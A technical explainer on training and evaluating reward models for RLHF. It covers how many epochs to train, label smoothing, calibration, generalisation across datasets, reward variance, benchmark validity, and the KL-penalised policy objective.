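$$L(\Delta) = 0.7\,\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + 0.3\,\log(1+e^{\Delta}).$$

| Score gap in favour of A | Predicted chance that a judge prefers A | Expected loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
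| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.69 | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.51 | 70% |
| −5 | 1% | 3.51 | 30% |

No gap can bring the loss below 0.61, because the judges disagree. Once the gap passes 1.8, the loss is higher than if the model had scored the two answers equally, and at a gap of 5 it is two and a half times the minimum. Accuracy stays at 70% because A still has the higher score, so a team that tracks only accuracy would not notice the rise in loss. The last row applies if the network memorised the pair's one training label and that label came from a judge in the minority, as it would for three in ten pairs of this kind.

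Memorising the training pairs can affect held-out comparisons only indirectly, because they involve different texts. It can increase the overall size of the scores, since the easiest way to widen thousands of score gaps at once is to make the weights in the head larger, which also widens the gaps on new pairs. It can also change the network's internal features to fit accidental details of the training texts. The same details then add random errors to the scores of new answers, which puts some pairs in the wrong order.

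Stretched scores are easy to repair, since dividing them all by a constant brings the gaps back to a sensible size. In the example, dividing by 5.9 turns a gap of 5 into one of 0.85. But this doesn't correct pairs that are in the wrong order. Stretching has no effect on best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the answers. In reinforcement learning, multiplying all the scores by five has the same effect as dividing the strength of the KL penalty by five, unless the developers rescale the scores first.

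### Answers that appear in very few comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, argue that overfitting and over-optimisation both happen because the usual loss works badly when some answers appear in many comparisons and others in hardly any. Their main example has three possible answers with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has a thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2, but only one between answers 1 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answer 1 wins each comparison with a probability of 0.73.

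The thousand comparisons give a reliable estimate of the gap between answers 1 and 2. Answers 1 and 3 are compared only once, so if training continues until the loss stops falling, the gap between them grows without limit in the winner's favour. Answer 3 wins with a probability of 0.27. If it does, a policy that maximises the learned score will always give answer 3, which has a true score of zero.

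Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this example. For any dataset size n above 500, they construct a case in which each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving answer 3. The chance that answer 3 appears exactly once is then at least 0.36, and the chance that it wins that comparison is at least 0.26. Multiplying the two shows that the fully trained model has at least a 9% chance of an expected loss larger than any given number.

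The risk grows with the number of rarely compared answers. If ten answers are each compared with answer 1 once, the probability that at least one of them wins is $1-0.73^{10}$, about 96%. A policy trained to maximise the score will find that answer. More data helps only if it includes more comparisons of the rare answers. In language, almost every answer is rare, because a dataset typically contains each exact text only once or a few times.

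The example exaggerates the problem by giving every answer a separate score. A neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so comparisons between other answers also affect the score of answer 3 and usually stop it from diverging to infinity. This effect weakens as the network memorises individual texts, because their scores become more independent of each other.

Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why short training works. They show that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent on the complete dataset gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-answer example, answer 1 would be expected to beat answer 2 about 731 times and lose 269 times. Even if answer 1 loses its one comparison with answer 3, its wins minus losses come to about +461, compared with +1 for answer 3 and about −462 for answer 2. The policy would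 therefore correctly choose answer 1.

An epoch for a real reward model consists of hundreds of steps, so this result describes only the beginning of training. Wins minus losses is also a crude score, since an answer that wins 60 of 100 comparisons gets +20 while one that wins 9 of 10 gets only +8. Stopping early avoids extreme scores for rare answers but favours answers that appear often. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates after one step may still be far from the truth.

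### Updating the labels during training

The remedy they propose, iterative data smoothing, lets training continue but weakens the labels as it goes. Every comparison starts with a target of 1 for the answer the judge chose. After each epoch, the program mixes the old target with the model's own prediction:

$$t_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,t_{\text{old}} + w\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the other's, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The next epoch uses the new targets as soft labels.

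In their experiments with neural networks, $w$ was 0.7. If the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 69% after the first epoch, the target falls from 1 to 0.78, and the best reward gap for this pair becomes 1.28 instead of infinity. If the model gives the judge's choice only 31%, the target falls to 0.52, and the pair becomes almost a tie. So a label that contradicts what the network has learned from the rest of the data loses most of its influence on training before the network can memorise it.

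The same thing happens to correct labels that the model gets wrong because it has not yet learned enough, so the method relies on the first epoch having taught the network something useful. Zhu and colleagues observed larger improvements after the first epoch with larger models, and suggest that the larger models may have estimated the labels more accurately.

Zhu and colleagues' theory depends on scores and targets changing at different speeds. If two answers are compared often, their scores reach the right gap before the targets have moved much. If they are compared rarely, the targets drift to one half before the scores have moved much, so the pair has little lasting effect. But with unlimited training, all the targets would end at one half and all the scores would be equal, so the method only delays the need to stop training. They also designed a version without this flaw, in which training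 can end at the true scores, but it did worse in preliminary tests and overfitted.

The first tests of iterative data smoothing used simulated datasets of 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 answers. The expected loss kept falling with this method but eventually rose with ordinary training. Each simulation used only one random seed.

The second test used prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The labels came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, and its scores determined the probability of each label. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, whereas with smoothing it fell steadily and then levelled off.

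They then took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method and trained a small policy against it. The 6-billion-parameter judge's score for the policy started to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. The comparison is fair because both reward models were used at their best checkpoint. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, test accuracy barely fell with further epochs, yet the policies still differed clearly.

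The result supports the idea that noisy single labels cause the damage, since the labels in this experiment were deliberately noisy and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It is weaker evidence for data from people, who make systematic mistakes that averaging doesn't remove. Zhu and colleagues say that bias in the data may also contribute. Their experiments also don't show whether updating the labels works better than a simpler change, such as lowering the learning rate from the second epoch onwards. A lower rate might achieve part of the same effect, because immediately after an update with $w=0.7$, each pair affects the scores only 30% as strongly as before.

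### The evidence for a single epoch

InstructGPT and the experiments by Zhu and colleagues both suggest that validation loss rises soon after the first epoch. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a more drastic failure, in which the company's reward models memorised a great deal and their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The report gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the collapse was or how Cohere measured performance.

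After one epoch, Cohere continued training on different data. The first stage was a single pass over 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which several reward models together had relabelled. It took about 3,900 updates in batches of 1,024, with a peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$. The second stage used the 350,000 better comparisons in batches of 16, with a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. One pass over this smaller set takes about 21,900 updates, more than five times as many as the first stage, but each changes the network much less.

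Some second-stage labels came from the strength of people's preferences and others from groups of models. If the models contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. For its most reliable pairs, Cohere set the target at 0.999, or at 0.5 for a tie. With a target of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\log 999$, about 6.9, so even a label that Cohere treats as certain doesn't push the gap towards infinity. Cohere doesn't report whether soft labels alone would have made a second epoch safe.

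Training on the noisy data first makes sense given how memorisation works. The network is still learning general patterns at that stage, and it sees each label only once. The reliable data come last, when the learning rate is low and the network needs only finer corrections.

### The evidence for a second epoch

Malik and colleagues tested the one-epoch rule. They noticed that several recent reward models with strong results, including the first Skywork-Reward models, had been trained for two epochs or more without explanation. As part of a project in which they trained 120 reward models, they varied the number of epochs and the learning rate. Most of these runs started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. The training data were either Tülu 3's 270,000 pairs or Skywork's 80,000.

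| Starting model and data | Peak learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu pairs | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | **60.1** | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu pairs | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | **63.5** | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu pairs | $2\times10^{-5}$ | **55.6** | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Skywork pairs | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | **66.7** | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu pairs | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | **63.7** | 62.2 |

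Training for two epochs gave the highest average score on RewardBench 2 in four of the five settings, and one epoch was best at the highest learning rate. Three epochs never scored highest, and Malik and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments. They list the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of those models had trained for two epochs.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. Elsewhere in the study, two reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9. A gap of about one point can therefore arise by chance. The gain of 0.3 points with Qwen is too small to show an improvement, and the gain of 1.1 points with the Skywork pairs may be too. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points with the Tülu pairs are probably real, as is the loss of almost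 six points over three epochs at the highest learning rate.

The scores for the nine runs on the Tülu pairs follow a simple pattern when compared by the product of the learning rate and the number of epochs. One epoch at $3\times10^{-6}$ and three at $1\times10^{-6}$ give the same product and the same score, 60.0. The score rises to 63.5 as the product grows to $6\times10^{-6}$, then falls steadily to 49.8 at $6\times10^{-5}$. One interpretation is that the runs at low learning rates had not trained enough after one epoch, and the second epoch made up the shortfall. Nine runs on one dataset cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a team should choose the two settings together.

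New data may still be a better use of computing time than a second epoch on the same data. A reward model trained for one epoch on the Tülu and Skywork pairs together, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, scored 67.9. It scored 4.4 points higher than a model trained for two epochs on the Tülu pairs alone, and processed fewer examples in total. However, the Skywork pairs suit this test unusually well, since a model trained for one epoch on them alone scored 65.6.

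Malik and colleagues used some of the reward models to train policies with PPO and tested the policies on nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. The worst reward model in the table, trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate, raised the score to 60.2. The other reward models trained on the Tülu pairs from the same starting model raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, so further epochs did no visible harm. However, these scores come from the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so they would not show any damage a bad reward model did late in training.

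Best-of-N was more sensitive. When the reward models chose among 16 answers to questions from seven test sets, the model trained for one epoch at the highest learning rate averaged 51.5, while the one trained for three epochs at that rate averaged 48.0. Because best-of-N ignores the size of the scores, the extra epochs must have worsened the ranking of the answers.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. Ouyang and colleagues saw the validation loss get worse, while RewardBench 2 mainly measures which answer gets the highest score, so both results can be right. For example, a reward model might be correct on 68% of held-out pairs after one epoch and score the two answers in every pair 0.75 apart, which gives a loss of 0.63. If a second epoch raised accuracy to 69% but widened the gap to 2, the loss would rise to 0.75 because the predicted probabilities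 would be worse.

Similarly, the validation loss of InstructGPT's SFT models began to rise after one epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of their answers, so Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 epochs. They did not report that further epochs benefited the reward model itself. The difference between loss and other measures also cannot explain Malik and colleagues' results at their highest learning rate, where accuracy fell too.

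The learning rate may also help explain why a second epoch harms some reward models and not others. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a second epoch helped most at one learning rate and did harm at another. InstructGPT's peak of $9\times10^{-6}$ lies between the two, and the $4\times10^{-5}$ of Cohere's first stage lies above both. The models harmed by a second epoch may have already learned as much as they could in the first. This is a conjecture, since the effect of a learning rate depends on batch size, and Cohere doesn't give the settings of the runs that collapsed. InstructGPT's results suggest that the learning rate isn't the whole explanation, because its reward model tolerated a 50% change in the rate but not a second epoch, so repetition itself seems to have done the damage there.

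Cohere reports the worst failure despite having millions of comparisons, while two epochs on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons did no harm. Dataset size therefore explains less about the effect of further epochs than one might expect, given that a larger dataset should be harder to memorise.

Label noise probably matters more, although no experiment has varied it on its own. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in the Tülu pairs, and a single model is likely to be more consistent than 40 contractors. When labels are inconsistent, a second epoch trains the reward model again on random labelling errors as well as on the real pattern.

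The amount of label noise can vary between preference datasets. For *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models based on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets. Held-out accuracy was 61.5% on human judgements of long answers to questions, 70% on pairs ranked by StackExchange votes, and 80% on pairs that a language model had written to be better and worse. Some of this spread must come from differences in how hard the pairs are, but differences in label noise would have the same effect.

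When overtraining stretches the scores, the loss rises much more on some of these datasets than on others. If every score gap grows to 2, a reward model that is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.53, against a minimum of 0.50 for that accuracy. One that is right 61.5% of the time has a loss of 0.90, against a minimum of 0.67.

Hidden repetition in the data may also contribute. InstructGPT's data had up to nine answers per prompt, and even when comparisons are grouped by prompt, a second epoch repeats every answer along with all its wins and losses. It is unknown whether Cohere's 4 million comparisons contained repeated prompts or answers.

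### Deciding when to stop

Given these results, one epoch is a sensible default for noisy human labels, and a second epoch is worth testing when the learning rate is low or the labels are consistent. The test needs two or three training runs, which usually cost much less than collecting the labels.

1. **Remove hidden repeats.** Search the data for duplicate prompts and answers. Put all the pairs that share an answer into the same batch, and assign each prompt, with all its pairs, to the training, validation or test set.
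2. **Train for one full epoch** and let the learning rate fall to its planned minimum. Measure the loss and the accuracy on the validation set about ten times along the way. If the loss reaches its lowest point well before the end, the learning rate is probably too high or some repeats remain, and a second epoch is unlikely to help.
3. **Train again from the beginning for two epochs**, with a schedule that stretches over both. As in tests of dataset size, each run needs its own complete schedule, so neither an extension of the first run nor the midpoint of the second would give a fair comparison.
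4. **Correct the size of the scores.** For each of the two models, find the constant that gives the lowest validation loss when all the scores are divided by it. Any difference in loss that remains comes from the ordering and relative spacing of the answers, which a constant can't repair.
5. **Compare the corrected models** on the same validation pairs. Keep the second epoch only if it lowers the loss by more than two runs with different random seeds usually differ, and if accuracy has not fallen. Then measure the chosen model once on the test set, which has played no part in the choice.

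If the corrected losses are about equal, the one-epoch model is the better choice, because it has had less opportunity to memorise individual answers, and memorisation may have effects that don't show up on the validation set. If two epochs give a clearly lower loss, the team should also try one epoch at twice the learning rate. If that does equally well, the first run was too short, and the team can get the same benefit without repeating any data.

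A team that can do only one training run should train for one epoch. If its comparisons vary in quality, it can follow Cohere and train on the less reliable ones first, then on the best ones at a much lower learning rate.

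## Checking the reward model before using it

A validation set is enough to choose between one and two epochs of training. Before training a policy on the reward model's scores, a team also needs to know whether the scores remain reliable for other judges, other kinds of prompt and the answers its own policy generates. The checks below start with data similar to the training set and progress to data that differs more from it.

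### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. If both the prompts and the answers are new, accuracy measures how well the reward model generalises to new requests from the same users, judged by the same people. It does not measure how well the reward model handles requests from other users, the preferences of other judges or answers from other language models.

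Random guessing would score 50%, but a rule based only on answer length can do much better. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the preferred answer was the longer one in six public datasets. It was longer in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34% in RAIL, a set about harmful requests. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore be right on about 66% of RAIL. A team should test such rules on its own pairs and split the reward model's accuracy by whether the longer answer won, as Wang and colleagues did with their forum votes.

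### Log loss and calibration

Overtraining a reward model can raise its log loss (the training loss, calculated on held-out pairs) while its accuracy stays the same. The loss alone doesn't show whether the model puts answers in the wrong order or gives score gaps of the wrong size, so a team should also test calibration to check the gaps directly.

A reward model is well calibrated if judges choose about 75% of the answers that it gives a 75% chance of winning. To check this, the team sorts the held-out pairs into bands by the probability the model gives to the higher-scoring answer. Suppose that probability averages 75% in a band of 1,000 pairs, but judges chose the higher-scoring answer in only 620. A probability of 75% corresponds to a score gap of 1.10, and 62% to a gap of 0.49, so the gaps in this band are about 2.2 times too wide. If the other bands show the same ratio, dividing all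 the scores by 2.2 corrects the calibration.

Scaling the rewards by a single constant won't help if the gaps between scores are too wide for mathematics requests and too narrow for letter-writing requests, so the team should repeat the test for each kind of request. Otherwise the policy will learn most from the requests with the widest gaps, even if those gaps are unreliable.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a reward model is useful. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a policy can't learn anything from its scores.

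### Judges left out of training

Held-out pairs normally come from the same labellers as the training pairs, so a reward model can do well on them by learning those labellers' habits. OpenAI's InstructGPT team tested for this by splitting its labellers into five groups. It trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. Accuracy was 69.6% (± 0.9) for the labellers left out and 72.4% (± 0.4) for those in the training groups.

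The loss of 2.8 points is small compared with the 22 points by which the reward models beat chance, so most of what the models had learned was common to the labellers. But the labellers all worked on the same project under the same instructions, so the experiment could not reveal a bias they all shared.

An accuracy of 70% can be close to the maximum possible, because the test labels come from judges who disagree with one another. For InstructGPT, that maximum lies between 72.6% and 84%. Its reward models reached 72.4%, achieving almost all of the possible improvement over random guessing if the maximum is 72.6%, but only two thirds of it if the maximum is 84%.

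To narrow this range, a team can collect several votes on some of the test pairs and score the reward model on the pairs where all the judges agree. The highest possible score on those pairs is close to 100%, so a low score means the reward model itself is the problem.

### Changed preferences

Le and colleagues changed the whole dataset between training and testing. They used three sets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trained reward models on one set at a time, and tested them on the others in the same category without further training. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on the original labels of the helpfulness sets. HelpSteer3 is the successor to HelpSteer2, and the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

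| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic helpfulness | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.3%** | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.8% | **72.6%** | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | **77.3%** |

Some test sets are harder than others, so it is fairest to compare scores within each column. On Anthropic's pairs, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored almost 12 points lower than the one trained on Anthropic's own data. Training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across both categories and two model families. In one strange exception among the harmlessness sets, a Llama reward model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on that set's own labels scored 89.3%.

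The study mainly tested training on labels from a weaker model. A reward model with about 1 billion parameters was trained on half of each training set, then labelled the other half to train an 8-billion-parameter model. With HelpSteer3 as the training set, the larger Llama model scored 75.7% accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on Anthropic's pairs after plain training on these labels. A variant of the training that encouraged confident predictions gave 71.9% and 61.0%. A team with only the HelpSteer3 validation set would have picked the first model, which was hardly better than chance on Anthropic's pairs.

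Le and colleagues' own method adds a penalty that keeps the network's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. It scored 77.6% and 61.2% in the same test. Across all the experiments, its average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets was 5.5 points, compared with 6.4 for plain training on the weak labels. Training on the original labels still left a shortfall of 5.2 points, so better handling of weak labels can't improve the result much further.

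The losses also affect the choice of answers. When reward models trained on the weak labels had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers, the one trained on UltraFeedback picked correctly 53.6% of the time and the one trained on HelpSteer3 45.2%.

These datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote the answers and in what the judges valued. The average preferred answer has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The study therefore can't show which difference lowers the score, but it does show that a validation score from one dataset may not carry over to another that is also supposed to measure helpfulness.

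### Answers from the policy to be trained

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's outputs. A team can therefore sample two answers from the SFT model for each of a few hundred training prompts, have judges compare them, and measure how often the reward model prefers the same answer as the judges.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how much this can change the result. They trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The training sets differed in the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the labels and served as the gold reward, the experiment's measure of true quality.

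The reward model trained entirely on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs from UltraFeedback but on only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained entirely on the policy's answers was right on 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's. A test on UltraFeedback pairs alone would have favoured the first reward model, even though the second was more accurate on this policy's answers. In these experiments, training the policy with a reward model that was accurate only on other models' answers tended to raise the score from that reward model without raising the gold reward.

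This check covers only the start of training, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

### How far apart the scores are

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders the answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update raises an answer's probability according to how far its score is above the average for that prompt. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the updates barely change the policy.

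Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a score and the mean score when the answers come from the policy:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's mean score on prompt $x$. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies $V$ by a hundred, so the variances of two reward models are comparable only if their scores are on the same scale.

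Suppose two reward models both rank six answers to a prompt correctly. The policy writes answers 2 to 5 with a probability of 25% each. Answer 1 comes from a much better language model and answer 6 from a much worse one. Each reward model's scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.7 across the six answers, so the two sets of scores are on the same scale.

| Answer | Score from A | Score from B | Probability after one update with A | Probability after one update with B |
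|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (better model) | 2.5 | 2.94 | – | – |
| 2 (policy) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 35% | 27% |
| 3 (policy) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 27% | 26% |
| 4 (policy) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 21% | 24% |
| 5 (policy) | −1.5 | −0.3 | 17% | 23% |
| 6 (worse model) | −2.5 | −2.94 | – | – |

The last two columns come from one step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, for a policy that stores a separate number for each answer. Both reward models are 100% accurate and would pick the same answer in best-of-N sampling. But the variance of the scores over the policy's answers is 1.25 for A and 0.05 for B, and A improves the policy much faster. Multiplying B's scores by five would make the gaps between answers 2 to 5 equal to A's. It would also put answers 1 and 6 almost 15 points from the average, so if the policy ever wrote an answer like them, that answer would dominate the update.

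Razin and colleagues prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes at least a time proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the learned score. In the example, the variance is 25 times smaller, so the lower bound is 2.9 times as long.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make the policy improve arbitrarily slowly, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly. The second does this by giving one good answer a score far above all the others. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, so it doesn't show what usually happens in practice.

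The Pythia experiment included a sixth reward model, made by compressing the gaps between gold reward scores without changing their order. Its accuracy was 100% and its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models. It raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate trained models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models worked better than the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

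After one epoch of policy training, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's answers, it was −0.28, largely because of the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These coefficients are only a rough guide because they come from so few reward models.

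High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the gold reward didn't rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. Which of the four worked best also depended on the starting policy. Even in the first experiment, with long enough training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when training used the trained reward models than when it used the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell.

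Measuring the spread requires no human labels. A team can sample about ten answers per prompt from its policy, put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale and compare their variances.

### Which errors matter most

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some members of the same group, examines which reward model errors do the most harm. An answer's influence on the update depends on its probability as well as its score. Suppose the average reward is 0.2. An excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1% has an influence of $0.01\times0.8=0.008$. A mediocre answer with a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30% has an influence of $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, about eleven times as large. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre answer for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gave this answer a low score would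 help.

By the same reasoning, an error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect at first. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens quickly, and the longer training continues, the rarer the answer has to be at the start for the error to stay harmless.

Weighted accuracy counts each ranking mistake according to the harm it should, in theory, do to a particular policy. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, it usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A team inspecting its reward model's mistakes should start with the bad answers that its policy produces often and the reward model scores highly.

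### Benchmark scores

A public benchmark lets a team compare its reward model with others on the same questions. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues used in their study of epochs, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished requests that people sent to chatbots, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models.

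Most prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts fall into six domains:

- **Factuality** (475 prompts): the wrong answers contain errors of fact, some of which language models inserted on request. Two other language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- **Precise instruction following** (160): only one answer obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u, which a program can check. All four answers come from the same language model, so that their general quality is similar.
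- **Mathematics** (183): the researchers chose the reference solution by majority vote among sampled answers and then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety** (450): the reward model has to recognise when an answer should comply with a request and when it should refuse.
- **Focus** (495): the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt.
- **Ties** (102): several answers are equally right, as when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

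The Ties score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. This resembles a calibration test, since a reward model that strongly favours "red" over "green" when both are correct would train the policy to have an arbitrary preference.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. The best reward model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions. Most answers are right or wrong by a fixed standard, so the benchmark measures little of people's taste, and disagreement between judges limits these scores much less than it limits accuracy on human preferences.

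Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict results in use. For best-of-N, they gave 113 reward models the same 16-answer test as in their epoch experiments. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. They generated the answers with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model because stronger models got too many of the 16 right for the choice to matter. The correlation may therefore be lower with a strong generator.

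For PPO, they trained the same SFT model, which started at 54.1, with 17 different reward models.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, training data include the Tülu pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
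| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but among the nine in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. The three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best responses in best-of-N, yet they hardly improved the policy. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the 17 published results, is 0.72 with the three flipped-label models included and −0.72 without them.

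The mismatch that caused this was only in later training, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model. Two reward models built on Tülu 3 but trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse than the first group. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap between the matched and mismatched models, and older benchmarks did not predict it either.

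The cause of the poor PPO results is still unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do. This might pull a Tülu policy towards an unfamiliar style, but they did not test whether it explains the results. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own SFT model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

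Other groups have also found benchmarks unreliable for this purpose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always give a better policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes a more serious failure with two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of returning only a number. The two models had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and the researchers used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's average result on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. A short trial run can reveal such a problem before the main run if the team judges the policy by something other than the reward model's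 score.

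## Using the scores as the reward in policy optimisation

Once a reward model has passed these checks, developers freeze its weights and train the policy on its scores. InstructGPT used PPO with a penalty on the KL divergence. Later methods use the same scores but keep fewer networks in memory, and some use the scores only to rank the answers.

### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt that has no human label. The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores the finished text. A frozen copy of the starting model then computes the probability of each token in the answer, and the program compares these probabilities with the policy's. It subtracts a penalty from the reward where the policy's probability is higher and adds a small bonus where it is lower. The learning algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that tokens followed by more reward than expected become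 more likely and the others less likely. In the next step, the updated policy answers new prompts.

In practice, each step uses a batch of several hundred sampled answers, because the reward from a single answer gives a very noisy estimate of how the weights should change.

### The objective

Over many steps, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

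Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ the policy, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so the objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of points of score subtracted per nat of divergence. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a one-point gain in score offsets 50 nats.

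This objective has an exact solution. The expression in brackets equals $-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}$, which on average is highest when the policy's probabilities are proportional to the denominator:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by $e$, about 2.7. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it multiplies them by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, and would almost always give the highest-scoring answer. InstructGPT's training presumably stopped long before reaching that policy, so the number of updates, as well as the penalty, limited how far the model moved from its starting point.

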